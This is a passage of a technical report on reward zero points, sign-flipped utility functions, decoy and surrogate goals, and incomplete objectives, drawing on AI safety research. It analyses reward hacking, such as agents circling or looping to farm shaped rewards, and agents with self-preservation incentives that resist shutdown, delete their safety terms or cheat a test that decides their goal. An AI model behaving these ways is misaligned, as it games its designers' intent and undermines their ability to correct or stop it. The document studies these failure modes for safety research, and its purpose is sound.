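to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies the value of rewards once for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the additions cancel along the way. Going from s₁ to s₂ and then to s₃ adds Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂), which is just Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁). The route makes no difference, so the agent can't earn more by taking a detour. The paper also proves a converse. Apart from the positive linear transformations of ordinary utility theory, any other addition can make a worse policy look best, unless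 the designers know something more about the task.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the danger with a bicycle. The rider gets −1 for each move and 100 for reaching a goal. To encourage progress, the designers add 3 to every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the rider gains 1 from every pair of moves and earns more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. A potential-based addition would also subtract 3 from every move back, so each pair would lose 2. Something similar happened in a 1998 bicycle simulation that Klassen cites. Its designers rewarded driving towards the goal without punishing driving away, and the agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

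The theorem also explains the maze. When γ is below 1, giving every state a potential Φ of −c/(1 − γ) adds a constant c to every reward, because γΦ − Φ then equals c. Tasks that end need an extra condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard one, which is that the potential must be 0 in every state where a run can end. The addition on the last step is therefore c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This is the discounted total the agent would get from receiving c on the last step and on every later step forever. So a shift is safe if it also covers the time after the run ends, as in the last row of the maze table.

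### Learned rewards that favour staying or leaving

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same problem in simulated robots that learn by imitation. In the methods they studied, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert's demonstration, and the agent gets a reward based on D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log(D), which is never positive. Both give higher rewards for expert-like behaviour, but the software implicitly treats all rewards after the end of a run as 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to prolong the run under the first formula and to end it early under the second.

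Their simplest example has an expert who moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An agent could instead step back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move. The step back earns about nothing, since the expert never makes it, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. With the discriminator values they give and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) finds that the agent may still loop to collect more reward even with an ideal discriminator, one that rewards every expert action and nothing else.

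Hopper is a simulated robot that earns more the longer it stays up. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always answered 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent that copied the demonstrations directly. When a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. The arm succeeded when the system could also learn a reward for the state after the end. These experiments measured success at the task rather than harm, but they show that the choice of zero point can change what trained agents do.

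### Death as an implicit zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that nobody could build. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that an agent maximising its total reward then behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though nobody specified that reward.

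The consequences are clearest for a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids actions that would certainly kill it. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death the best possible outcome, and if all the rewards are then below 0, the agent will kill itself at the first opportunity.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can change an agent's choice even if the rewards all stay positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a dangerous action that gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the agent receives it. With the paper's discounting, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the danger is worth 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards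 makes the safe policy worth 0.4 and the dangerous one worth about 0.47.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability is a chance of death. They know of no strong argument for treating it that way, and suggest treating it as ignorance about what happens next. In one version of their proposal, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. Shifting utility changes the value of that continuation by the same amount as everything else, so the shift no longer affects the choice. In the example, the dangerous policy is then ahead by a third of a point wherever we put zero. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism. But their doubts are about AIXI's probabilities and don't affect the maze or the robots, where runs do end and the software counts everything afterwards as 0.

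If an agent gets 0 once it stops running, the choice of zero point can protect against an error that flips the sign of its whole reward. Suppose the agent's reward at each step is the designers' utility for the state of the world, plus 101 to make every reward positive. Flourishing then gives 201 per step and mass suffering gives 1. If the error flips these to −201 and −1, the agent does best by stopping. This works only if the agent gives no weight to what happens after it stops. An agent that cares about the future of the world, whether or not it is still running, would still rank mass suffering first.

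This protection has a serious drawback, because a correctly signed agent with these rewards would rather continue in a world of mass suffering than stop. It would therefore have a strong reason to resist attempts to switch it off. Martin and colleagues consider the opposite arrangement, in which a correctly signed agent has negative rewards and destroys itself once it is capable enough. They tentatively suggest this as a safeguard against runaway self-improvement, but warn that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous unless its designers gave it a safe way to end itself. A sign error would make this agent's rewards positive, and it would then try to survive.

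## Utility functions designed to limit harm from a sign error

Rescaling a utility function does not change which outcome has the lowest utility, and an agent with a reversed sign pursues that outcome. To make such an agent do something other than cause mass suffering, designers must therefore assign some other outcome a utility at least as low. A working agent uses the same utilities, so every protection of this kind makes it either prefer mass suffering to that other outcome or be indifferent between the two, an attitude its designers do not share.

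The proposals differ in which outcome they assign the lowest utility. A floor assigns it to extinction and everything worse. A decoy term assigns it to a harmless event, such as a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. A third design, credited to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, assigns it to a flourishing world identical to the best one except for a trivial detail. The examples below reuse the earlier outcomes, and their numbers and derivations are this report's own unless a source is named.

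### A floor at extinction

One way to build a floor is to have the agent's utility function count only good things. Tomasik, in his essay on Reducing Suffering, calls this "positive utilitarianism" and jokes that protection against a sign error may be the only good argument for it. The other way is to give death and everything worse a single label, as Yudkowsky does. The two designs treat the mixed world, with 120 units of good and 150 of suffering, very differently.

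| Agent's utility function | Flourishing | Today | Empty | Mass suffering | Mixed | Working agent picks | Reversed agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G alone | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 | Mixed | Empty or mass suffering |
| G − S, with a floor at 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flourishing | Empty, mass suffering or mixed |

The floor on the total is the better design for a working agent, because the agent still counts suffering in full in every world that the designers prefer to extinction. An agent that values only G never counts suffering.

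Under either design, a reversed agent is indifferent between mass suffering and an empty world, so small differences between them would determine which it chooses. One such difference favours extinction, because people who are suffering might recover as long as they are alive. Suppose a world of mass suffering has a 1% chance of turning back into today's world, which has a utility of 10. With a floor at 0, the expected utility of the suffering world is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while that of an empty world is 0, so a reversed agent would choose the empty world.

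A working agent with this floor would keep the suffering going for the sake of that 1% chance, even though the designers value the suffering world at about −99 and the empty one at 0. The floor makes the agent prefer the worse world rather than be indifferent between the two.

An agent that does not care about suffering might also cause it because doing so is useful. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, suggests that a powerful AI might run detailed simulations of evolution or create worker programs that can suffer. He argues that an AI without an explicit preference against suffering would do this for even the slightest benefit to its goals. This applies to a reversed agent with a floor, because minds that only suffer leave its score unchanged. The floor would still prevent a lot of suffering. Tomasik expects incidental suffering to be far less dense than suffering that an AI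 produces on purpose.

#### Where to put the floor

In *Don't even think about hell*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one participant doubts that there is any zero point between positive and negative value. Utility theory supports the doubt, since adding a constant to every utility moves zero without changing any preference. But designers can build a floor without a natural zero by choosing which outcomes share the lowest utility. This choice greatly affects which gambles a working agent accepts. The last column below gives the chance of flourishing at which the agent would give up today's world for a gamble between flourishing and mass suffering.

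| Floor | Today | Empty | Mass suffering | Reversed agent picks | Chance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 10 | 0 | −50 | Mass suffering | 40% |
| 0 (the empty world) | 10 | 0 | 0 | Empty or mass suffering | 10% |
| 10 (today's world) | 10 | 10 | 10 | Today, empty or mass suffering | Any chance above zero |

A floor well below extinction offers no protection against outcomes worse than extinction, while a floor at today's world makes the working agent willing to risk everything for any improvement. The floor should therefore be at extinction or very slightly above it. If designers aim for extinction but set the floor one point too low, a reversed agent will prefer something worse than an empty world, although it gains nothing by making things worse than the floor. If they set it one point too high, the working agent only stops distinguishing extinction from worlds that are barely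 better.

So the objection about zero isn't a reason to reject the floor, but designers must still compare bad worlds with no world at all, which is hard because people disagree about which lives are worse than none. It is even harder if the agent values only good things, because the designers then need a zero for every kind of experience instead of one for the world as a whole. If they count mild misery as a small good, a working agent will create mildly miserable minds whenever doing so takes few resources.

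#### Learning a floor from people

Designers would probably have to teach an AI about good outcomes with examples, and one of Yudkowsky's readers objected that these examples would also reveal what people disvalue. Yudkowsky partly agrees, because a system with enough information to identify V, the full description of human values, can also identify the minimum of V.

His single label keeps the system from learning how outcomes worse than death rank, but only if the labellers use it. If they rate hundreds of outcomes that are all better than death, a learned function might continue the pattern downwards and score torture far below zero. The labellers would have to include some outcomes worse than death and give them exactly the same score as death.

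Labels also cannot control what the system learns from other sources. A language model trained on the web can describe in detail what people dread. This knowledge doesn't necessarily affect the model's objective, but an objective such as "do whatever people value most" would depend on it. If a sign error reversed that objective, the agent would seek out what people dread.

#### Minds that are almost happy

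A floor has no effect when the AI mistakenly scores a bad outcome above it. In Tomasik's scenario, an AI fills the universe with mentally ill minds without any sign error, because it wrongly scores those minds as good. Gloor warns of much the same failure.

Removing the suffering term could make this worse. Suppose an AI credits a faulty mind with 100 units of happiness when the mind really has 20, but measures its 80 units of suffering correctly. With G − S, the faulty mind scores 20 and a healthy one scores 100, so the AI builds healthy minds. With G alone, both score 100, and it might build either. The suffering term can offset a mistake about happiness, and putting a floor on G − S instead of removing S keeps that safeguard.

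Caring about more kinds of mind can also increase the potential harm. Based on neuron counts, Tomasik estimates that an AI might simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed to simulate one human. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human, so by their values a universe of miserable cows would contain more suffering than a universe of miserable people.

### A decoy term

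Designers could add a new worst outcome to the utility function instead of flattening its low end. Yudkowsky considers the utility function U = V + W, where W makes the appearance of a certain coded string on a piece of paper the worst possible outcome. The string is the output of a standard scrambling function with a number added, so nobody would write it by accident. A working agent has no reason to write it and mostly acts as if it were maximising V. If the sign of U flips, the agent fills the universe with these pieces of paper. This kills everyone, but is no worse than filling the universe with paperclips.

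Shifting V or W changes nothing here, so the decoy depends entirely on scale.

#### How large the decoy has to be

Suppose a reversed agent has R units of resources. Each unit lowers V by v if the agent spends it on suffering, or lowers W by w if the agent spends it on the decoy. If x units go to suffering, the agent's score is

vx + w(R − x) = wR + (v − w)x

When w is larger than v, the best choice is x = 0 and all resources go into paper. When w is smaller, all resources go into suffering. So the decoy works only if a unit of resources can do more damage to W than to V.

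This calculation assumes that every new piece of paper is as bad as the last. If a single piece already brings W to its minimum, a reversed agent writes that piece and spends the rest of its resources on suffering. A participant in *Don't even think about hell* raises this problem, noting that the best way to minimise V + W is to minimise both. W must therefore keep falling as the agent makes more of the decoy. Even then, the protection is incomplete if each extra unit of resources achieves less than the one before. With square-root returns, as in the earlier example of a reversed penalty, an agent with w twice as large as v still spends 20% of its resources on suffering.

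The same participant considers replacing the sum with min(V, W), the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose W is 1,000 when nobody has written the string and −1,000 when somebody has. Normally the minimum is V, so a working agent behaves correctly. A reversed agent writes the string, after which the minimum is −1,000 whatever happens to people, so it gains nothing by causing suffering. But if anyone else writes the string, the working agent also has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. The zero points do matter here, because if W were 0 in normal conditions, the working agent would score every good world at 0 and have no reason to prefer flourishing to an empty world.

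#### Why the agent might delete it

Yudkowsky rejects the simple version of the decoy because a capable agent would remove it. A working agent designing a successor would want to prevent the coded papers. It can see only two ways they might appear. A fault might reverse its objective, or someone might threaten to make them to extort something from it. Both depend on the agent's utility function penalizing the papers, so the agent can best satisfy W by building a successor without W. Yudkowsky describes such a utility function as not reflectively consistent, since an agent with it would choose to replace it.

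In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann, a researcher who works on preventing extreme suffering, suggests that designers could overcome this problem by making the agent care intrinsically about keeping its utility function as it is. He admits that it's unclear how to do this, since the agent might later have good reasons to change its goals. Another difficulty is that a sign error that flips the whole utility function also reverses the agent's desire to keep it, and it is hard to predict what an agent that dislikes its own goals would do to its successor.

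Yudkowsky proposes fixing this by choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway in the history of the universe. Removing W from the successor would then no longer prevent every such event, so the agent has a reason to keep W. But the agent also has a reason to spend resources on preventing these events, and the designers have to keep that spending small.

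We can work out how much room this leaves. Let each event lower utility by *a*. Let *n* be the number of events that would happen naturally, and N the number that a reversed agent could produce with all its resources. If mass suffering is L points worse than an empty world, a reversed agent prefers the decoy when aN is greater than L. A working agent can gain at most *na* by preventing the natural events, so it will never sacrifice more than that elsewhere. If the designers will tolerate a loss of up to ε, they need

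L/N < a < ε/n

With L = 100, ε = 0.1, ten natural events and a trillion possible ones, *a* can be between one ten-billionth and one hundredth of a point. This range is wide, so the decoy can meet both requirements as long as the event is rare in nature and easy to mass-produce.

The formula is less reassuring about L. Designers have to set *a* before they know how much suffering a reversed agent could create. If the agent discovers a way to create far more than they expected, suffering might outweigh the decoy. A high value of *a* would leave a large margin, but it would also make a working agent care more about the natural events and about anyone who threatens to cause more of them.

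#### Errors that miss the decoy

A decoy also fails if the error reverses only part of U. Suppose a world full of coded paper, with nobody alive, has V = 0 and W = −200.

| Fault | Agent maximises | Flourishing | Empty | Mass suffering | Paper world | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | V + W | 100 | 0 | −100 | −200 | Flourishing |
| Everything reversed | −V − W | −100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | Paper world |
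| V alone reversed | −V + W | −100 | 0 | 100 | −200 | Mass suffering |
| W alone reversed | V − W | 100 | 0 | −100 | 200 | Paper world |

If only V is reversed, the agent avoids making coded paper but causes mass suffering. This is a realistic risk, since the GPT-2 bug apparently reversed one term and left the other intact. Designers could reduce the risk by building the decoy into V, for example by training a single reward model to rate coded paper below everything else. Reversing that model's output would then reverse its ratings of both coded paper and suffering. The decoy would still fail if an error inside the model reversed only its ratings of suffering.

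The last row shows a danger that adding W creates. If only the decoy term has the wrong sign, an otherwise perfect agent kills everyone to make paper. The decoy is worth adding only if the designers think that this error is less likely than a reversal of the whole function, or that mass suffering would be much worse than extinction.

#### People who exploit it

Someone who knows about the decoy could use it to manipulate the agent. A participant in *Don't even think about hell* calls the design "incredibly insecure", because even a person with little power could do this by threatening to write the string. The objection is serious if a single piece of paper counts as the worst possible outcome, but weaker if each event subtracts a small fixed amount of utility. If that amount is a billionth of a point, someone would have to threaten a hundred billion events to match the 100 points between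 an empty world and mass suffering. If it is a hundredth of a point, ten thousand events would be enough. Designers should therefore choose an event that takes substantial effort to produce, which rules out anything a person can write by hand.

### A limited agent without the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky considers these patches mainly to show why he would rather leave the worst outcomes out of the objective. The early system he has in mind, which he calls a Task AGI, carries out particular tasks and avoids any effects that aren't on a list its operators have approved. It therefore avoids bad effects without having a description of the worst ones. If people label bad outcomes that are better than death, the system notices those outcomes and describes them to its operators.

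Flipping the sign of such an objective would presumably make the agent seek large, unapproved effects, which could easily kill everyone. However, even if an error removed parts of the objective and then reversed the rest, the objective would not single out any state worse than a universe of paperclips.

This handles the partial errors that make a decoy fail, and it doesn't require an estimate of how bad suffering could get. But the agent can't use human values to judge outcomes that its operators never considered, which designers who want an AI to run a hospital or an economy would find hard to accept. As with the floor, a reversed agent might cause suffering as a side effect, because its objective doesn't penalize suffering.

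### Multiplying by a switch

With the designs described so far, a sign error leads to extinction rather than something worse. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked whether any utility function leads to good outcomes when maximised and avoids bad ones when minimised. Armstrong's answer, quoted by Baumann, assigns a utility of 1 to one excellent outcome, B1, −1 to another, B2, and 0 to everything else. An agent that maximises this function aims for B1, and one that minimises it aims for B2.

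Armstrong adds that this depends on which probabilistic combinations of worlds the agent can create. Everything other than B1 and B2 scores 0, including today's world and mass suffering, so an agent offered a 1% chance of B1 and a 99% chance of mass suffering would score the gamble at 0.01 and give up today's world for it.

Forum users attribute a more useful version to Armstrong, which lets the agent tell ordinary outcomes apart. In this version, X is a trivial feature of the world that the agent can easily set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. U ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises XU. We can rescale the four outcomes' utilities to this range by adding 100 to each and dividing by 200.

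| Switch | Flourishing | Today | Empty | Mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X = −1 | −1 | −0.55 | −0.5 | 0 |

A working agent sets X to 1 and builds a flourishing world, which scores 1. A reversed agent looks for the lowest score in the table, which is −1, so it sets X to −1 and builds the same flourishing world. With X at −1, it maximises −(−1)U, which is U, so it also ranks every gamble as a working agent does and differs only in its setting of X.

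This is consistent with the proof that rescaling leaves the minimum in place, because multiplying by X is not a rescaling. Each world now has two versions, one for each setting of the switch, and the best world with the switch at −1 is now the minimum.

#### Where zero has to be

The construction depends on the zero point more than any other design here. An agent that controls X can always choose the sign of X that makes XU positive, so in effect it maximises the absolute value of U. If U can be negative, a very bad world may score as well as a very good one. The table shows the agent's best score for each outcome with different zero points, with the original utilities divided by 100 in the last two rows.

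| Position of zero | Flourishing | Mass suffering | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At mass suffering | 1 | 0 | Flourishing |
| At the empty world | 1 | 1 | Either |
| At today's world | 0.9 | 1.1 | Mass suffering |

If zero is set at today's world, the agent causes mass suffering even when it has the correct sign. In general, zero has to be closer to the worst outcome the agent can reach than to the best. If these outcomes have utilities m and M, zero must lie below (M + m)/2. For the four outcomes this midpoint is 0, but if the utility of mass suffering is really −1,000, the midpoint drops to −450. A designer who underestimates how bad the worst outcome is could therefore set zero too high, and the safety device would then lead to disaster. The safest course is to combine the switch with a floor, so that no outcome can score below 0.

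Designers have to set the floor on U correctly before multiplying U by X. Engineers often shift rewards so that the average is 0. Doing this to U would give many outcomes negative values, and the protection would fail.

#### Who controls the switch

The agent behaves well only if it expects X to take the value it wants. If someone jams the switch at −1, a working agent maximises −U, which makes mass suffering its best outcome. Anyone who could seize the switch could therefore use the agent as a weapon. If the switch will end up at 1 with probability r, whatever else happens, the agent's expected utility is (2r − 1)U, so it tries to minimise U when r is below one half.

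Armstrong reportedly suggested making X a historical fact, settled ten seconds after the system starts, so that nobody could tamper with it later. If the sign error is present from the start and the agent sets the switch in those ten seconds, the design still works, because the reversed agent chooses −1 and then builds a flourishing world. If the error occurs afterwards, X is already fixed at 1, so the agent maximises −U and can score at most 0. Whether this means extinction or something worse depends on where zero is set. If only mass suffering scores 0, the agent causes mass suffering. If a floor sets extinction and everything worse to 0, the agent is indifferent between them, as it would be with the floor and no switch.

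The construction protects against an error that multiplies XU, or U alone, by −1, as long as the agent can still set X. It does not protect against some other reversals. Suppose U is a learned probability that people would approve of an outcome, and a programmer swaps the "approve" and "disapprove" labels in the data, which is a fairly ordinary mistake. The system then learns 1 − U instead of −U. Since 1 − U still ranges from 0 to 1, the agent would pursue mass suffering even with a working switch. The construction also fails if an error reverses only the part of U that concerns suffering.

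### Backup utility functions

Designers could also prepare a second utility function for the agent to use when the first one fails. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, an essay on a website about preventing extreme suffering, describes such a proposal by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. The second function would be more cautious than ambitious, and might, for example, make the agent risk-averse so that it would rather compromise with other agents than fight them. Gloor suggests a similar backup goal and identifies two difficulties: people with different values have to agree on what counts as failure, and the backup has to take effect in the right circumstances.

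Designers can combine the two functions into one that equals U₁ if the agent passes some test and U₂ if it does not. This might remove the agent's reason to resist the switch to U₂, because the switch is already part of what it wants. But the agent still has a reason to influence the test result if it expects more utility from one function than from the other. If it expects 100 from U₁ and only 5 from U₂, it has a reason to make sure that it passes, by cheating if necessary. If the designers add 1,000 to every value of U₂, it has a reason to fail. Adding this constant would not change the agent's behaviour if U₂ were its whole utility function, but it does when U₁ does not receive the same constant.

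If U₁ and U₂ are parts of the same function, a sign error in the whole function reverses U₂ as well. The backup helps against a sign error only if the test can detect the error and the error does not affect U₂. It is better suited to faults in U₁, such as a mistaken idea of happiness.

The same essay also considers adding a strong term against causing suffering, but notes that no finite weight is reliable if the agent's other goals are unbounded. With a weight of a million on suffering, an agent would still accept one unit of suffering in exchange for more than a million units of something else. Putting an upper limit on the other goals solves this, but a heavier term is also more dangerous if its sign is reversed.

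A more recent version of the idea appears in *Plan B*, a talk about training language models to fail less severely. The speaker is interested in which goals would still be good for a misaligned AI to have, and in preventing spiteful or sadistic ones. Such training would avoid the problem of triggering a backup, because it would shape the values that remain when alignment fails.

### Surrogate goals and the scale they need

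Researchers have studied the decoy much more as a defence against threats than as a defence against sign errors. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016, credits Baumann with coining the term "surrogate goal" in 2017, and says Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. In Baumann's example, Alice comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. He hopes that a criminal who would have threatened to kill her will instead threaten to make the sphere, so that nobody dies if the criminal carries out the threat.

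The scale has to satisfy a different condition here: a harmless act should count about as much as the harm it replaces as a threat. Suppose a company's AI agent treats $100 that a rival spends on hostile advertising as a loss of 10 points. If it treats $100 that the rival burns as a loss of 5, the rival will go on threatening to advertise. If it treats the burned money as a loss of 20, the rival has a more effective threat than before and will probably use it more often. The best value is 10, or very slightly more. Baumann calls such a goal threatener-neutral because it makes threats neither more nor less attractive.

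A decoy against sign errors, by contrast, should weigh considerably more than the worst suffering, so that a reversed agent never prefers suffering. A single term can't be ideal against both sign errors and threats. If each unit of resources does twice as much damage through the decoy as through suffering, a reversed agent has a clear reason to choose the decoy, but a threatener can also threaten twice as much damage with the same resources.

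Even a threatener-neutral goal may fail to attract the threats. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, explains that a threatener may know things the target doesn't about what it would lose by carrying out each threat, and it may find that it would lose less with the original one. The target can allow for this by making the surrogate goal easier to threaten, but then it loses more to extortion. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off, focusing on what the threatener knows about these losses, including damage to its reputation. A threatener may also doubt that the target cares about the surrogate goal, since an agent that never spends anything on platinum spheres gives little sign of caring about them.

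Baumann also suggests a dormant goal, which makes the agent object to the sphere only when somebody creates it as part of a threat. This keeps the agent from wasting resources on spheres that appear for other reasons. The dormant goal would be almost useless against a sign error, because a reversed agent that fills the universe with spheres on its own initiative isn't carrying out a threat.

#### Surrogate goals in language models

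Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money the same way as to an equally costly threat of real harm. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with both kinds of threat, and compared how often the models gave in. One method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model on suitable responses. A third used three separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding threat of real harm, and respond to the translation.

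Fine-tuning was best at making the models respond the same way to the two kinds of threat. The three-step method did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did far worse. The team also tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody had made a threat. An ideal agent would behave in these scenarios as it did before it had the surrogate goal. The three-step method changed the probability of acting to save the money by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by more than 10 points when the models answered without reasoning first.

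These results suggest that a language model can treat a meaningless loss as important when someone threatens to cause it and mostly ignore it otherwise. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper appeared, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiments did not involve a sign error, and the three-step method would not help with one. It translates the threat before the model decides, so the model never acquires an aversion to burned money, and a reversed version of it would have no decoy to pursue. Fine-tuning at least changes the model, but training it to respond to threats in a certain way may not give it a general aversion that a sign error could reverse.

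### Systems with no single sign to reverse

All these designs require a utility function to modify, and actual minds may not have one. Baumann remarks that most humans probably don't, and a trained neural network contains no line of code that lists its goals. If a mind's motives consist of thousands of learned associations, there may be no single error that could reverse them all.

In a brain-like system, a simple reward signal can gradually shape a much more capable learner. If someone reverses the signal after the learner has become capable, each reward changes only a few of the learner's associations. For a while it will have both old and new motives, and it might stop working, alert its programmers or interfere with the signal. Designers could make it stop and report whenever its motives conflict this badly. If all its learned motives somehow flipped at once, it would probably become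 incompetent, because it would also dislike understanding things and having good ideas.

A sign error seems unlikely to suddenly and completely reverse the goals of a trained system that has no explicit utility function. The risk is greater during training, where developers often use an explicit numerical reward. GPT-2 had no identifiable utility function inside the network, yet reversing its reward during training still changed what it wrote. A gradual reversal can also become complete if nobody notices it.

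The designs therefore apply most directly to the reward, and there they face a further condition. Suppose an error like the GPT-2 bug reverses a language model's reward r but leaves its penalty for unusual text intact. The ideal reversed model then gives each kind of text a probability proportional to ρ × exp(−r/β), where ρ is the text's original probability and β the penalty's weight. For harmless decoy text to become more common than offensive text, its reward must be lower by more than

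β × ln(ρ of offensive text / ρ of decoy text)

If the original model was a million times less likely to write the decoy, the gap has to be more than about 14β. Yudkowsky's coded string would need an enormous gap, because the model would almost never produce it. Even that might not work, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model produces during training. A usable decoy would have to be something the model already writes occasionally, such as limericks about cheese, and the designers would have to accept a working model that never writes them.

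## Formal models of objectives that are incomplete or inaccurate

An agent with a reversed objective seeks the designers' worst outcome. An agent with an incomplete objective has no reason to seek that outcome, but it can still end up close to it, because the things its objective omits may take up resources that the agent could use for what the objective includes.

### Attributes that the objective leaves out

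In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this with a world that has several attributes people value. Increasing any attribute always makes people better off but uses more of a limited stock of resources. Each attribute has a lower bound, and the agent's objective includes only some of the attributes. The agent gradually changes the world, within the resource limit, until it can raise its objective no further.

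They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the agent could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes. That would raise the objective's value, so the state could not have been final.

The proof applies to any continuous objective that increases with every attribute it includes. The omitted attributes will therefore still fall to their minimum if designers double one weight, add a constant to the whole objective, or apply a continuous, increasing nonlinear function to it.

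Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16 (the starting scores are this reference's own). As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the other two at 0. An early test would therefore make the incomplete objective look good.

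### How far an omitted attribute can fall

The designers of the recommender end up only slightly worse off than they began. Unlimited loss requires two further conditions in the model. The first is that the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is always compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under the first condition, for any level of utility, however low, there is a lower bound that would make the agent eventually reduce people's utility to that level. They also prove the converse, that without the first condition this outcome is not guaranteed for some incomplete objectives.

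Whether the first condition holds depends on what they call sensitivity, which is the utility people gain from an attribute per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and approaches zero, provided that utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes and the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero. In other words, people gain less and less from more of what they already have in abundance, and their losses don't level off as they get less of what they lack.

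A small example made for this reference shows how much these details matter. Two attributes share a budget of 10 units, and the agent's objective includes only the first. Both start at 5, and people value each attribute at 1 − e⁻ˢ when its level s is zero or more. People's utility starts at about 2 in every case, and the table gives their final utility for three ways the value might fall below zero.

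| Lower bound of the omitted attribute | Falls ever more steeply (1 − e⁻ˢ) | Falls in a straight line (s) | Levels off (eˢ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| −5 | −146 | −4 | 0.0 |
| −10 | −22,024 | −9 | 0.0 |

If a variable left out of the objective has a lower bound of 0, the shape of the utility curve below zero is irrelevant and the loss is small, but if the bound is −10, the shape determines whether the result is disappointing or catastrophic. The number of people alive can't fall below zero, but the quality of their lives might fall far below it, so leaving out quality of life could be worse than leaving out the number of people.

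Designers can't change what people value, but they can cap the agent's objective. If the objective counts the first attribute only up to 6, the agent needs to take just one unit from the second. It then has no reason to take more, but it also has no reason to protect what is left.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain for people. Penalties for side effects are based on this idea, but it is hard to hold an attribute constant when nobody has listed it. The second is for people to replace the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this does not help, because the agent might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. If the agent never wastes resources,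 however, people can benefit by always giving it the attributes with the highest current sensitivity and changing the list before the agent has gone too far. Because the right weights change over time, a fixed set will eventually be wrong.

### When attributes are hard to separate

The model assumes that the agent can trade any attribute for any other. Because every attribute is valuable and uses resources, the attributes conflict by assumption. One critic accepts the mathematics but regards the model as a useful metaphor rather than a description of how objectives fail in practice.

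Each action a real agent takes affects many things at once. Among easily reached outcomes, the things people value often rise and fall together. A recommender that can only reorder existing videos may have difficulty raising engagement for years while driving community well-being to its minimum. The more attributes an objective includes, the harder it is to raise them all while ruining the ones it omits.

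On this view, each level of capability has a margin of error within which an incomplete objective still produces good results. A more capable agent can separate attributes that a weaker one could not, so the margin shrinks as capability grows, and an objective that worked well for one generation of agents may be outside the margin for the next. But a more capable agent may also be better at learning what people want, and the outcome depends on which ability improves faster. The reply is a good argument against expecting disaster from every omission, but it includes no estimate of the margin for any actual system.

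### Maximising a mixture of candidate objectives

Designers who are unsure of their objective could give the agent several candidate objectives, each with a probability of being correct, and have it maximise their probability-weighted sum. The result can be right even when it looks extreme.

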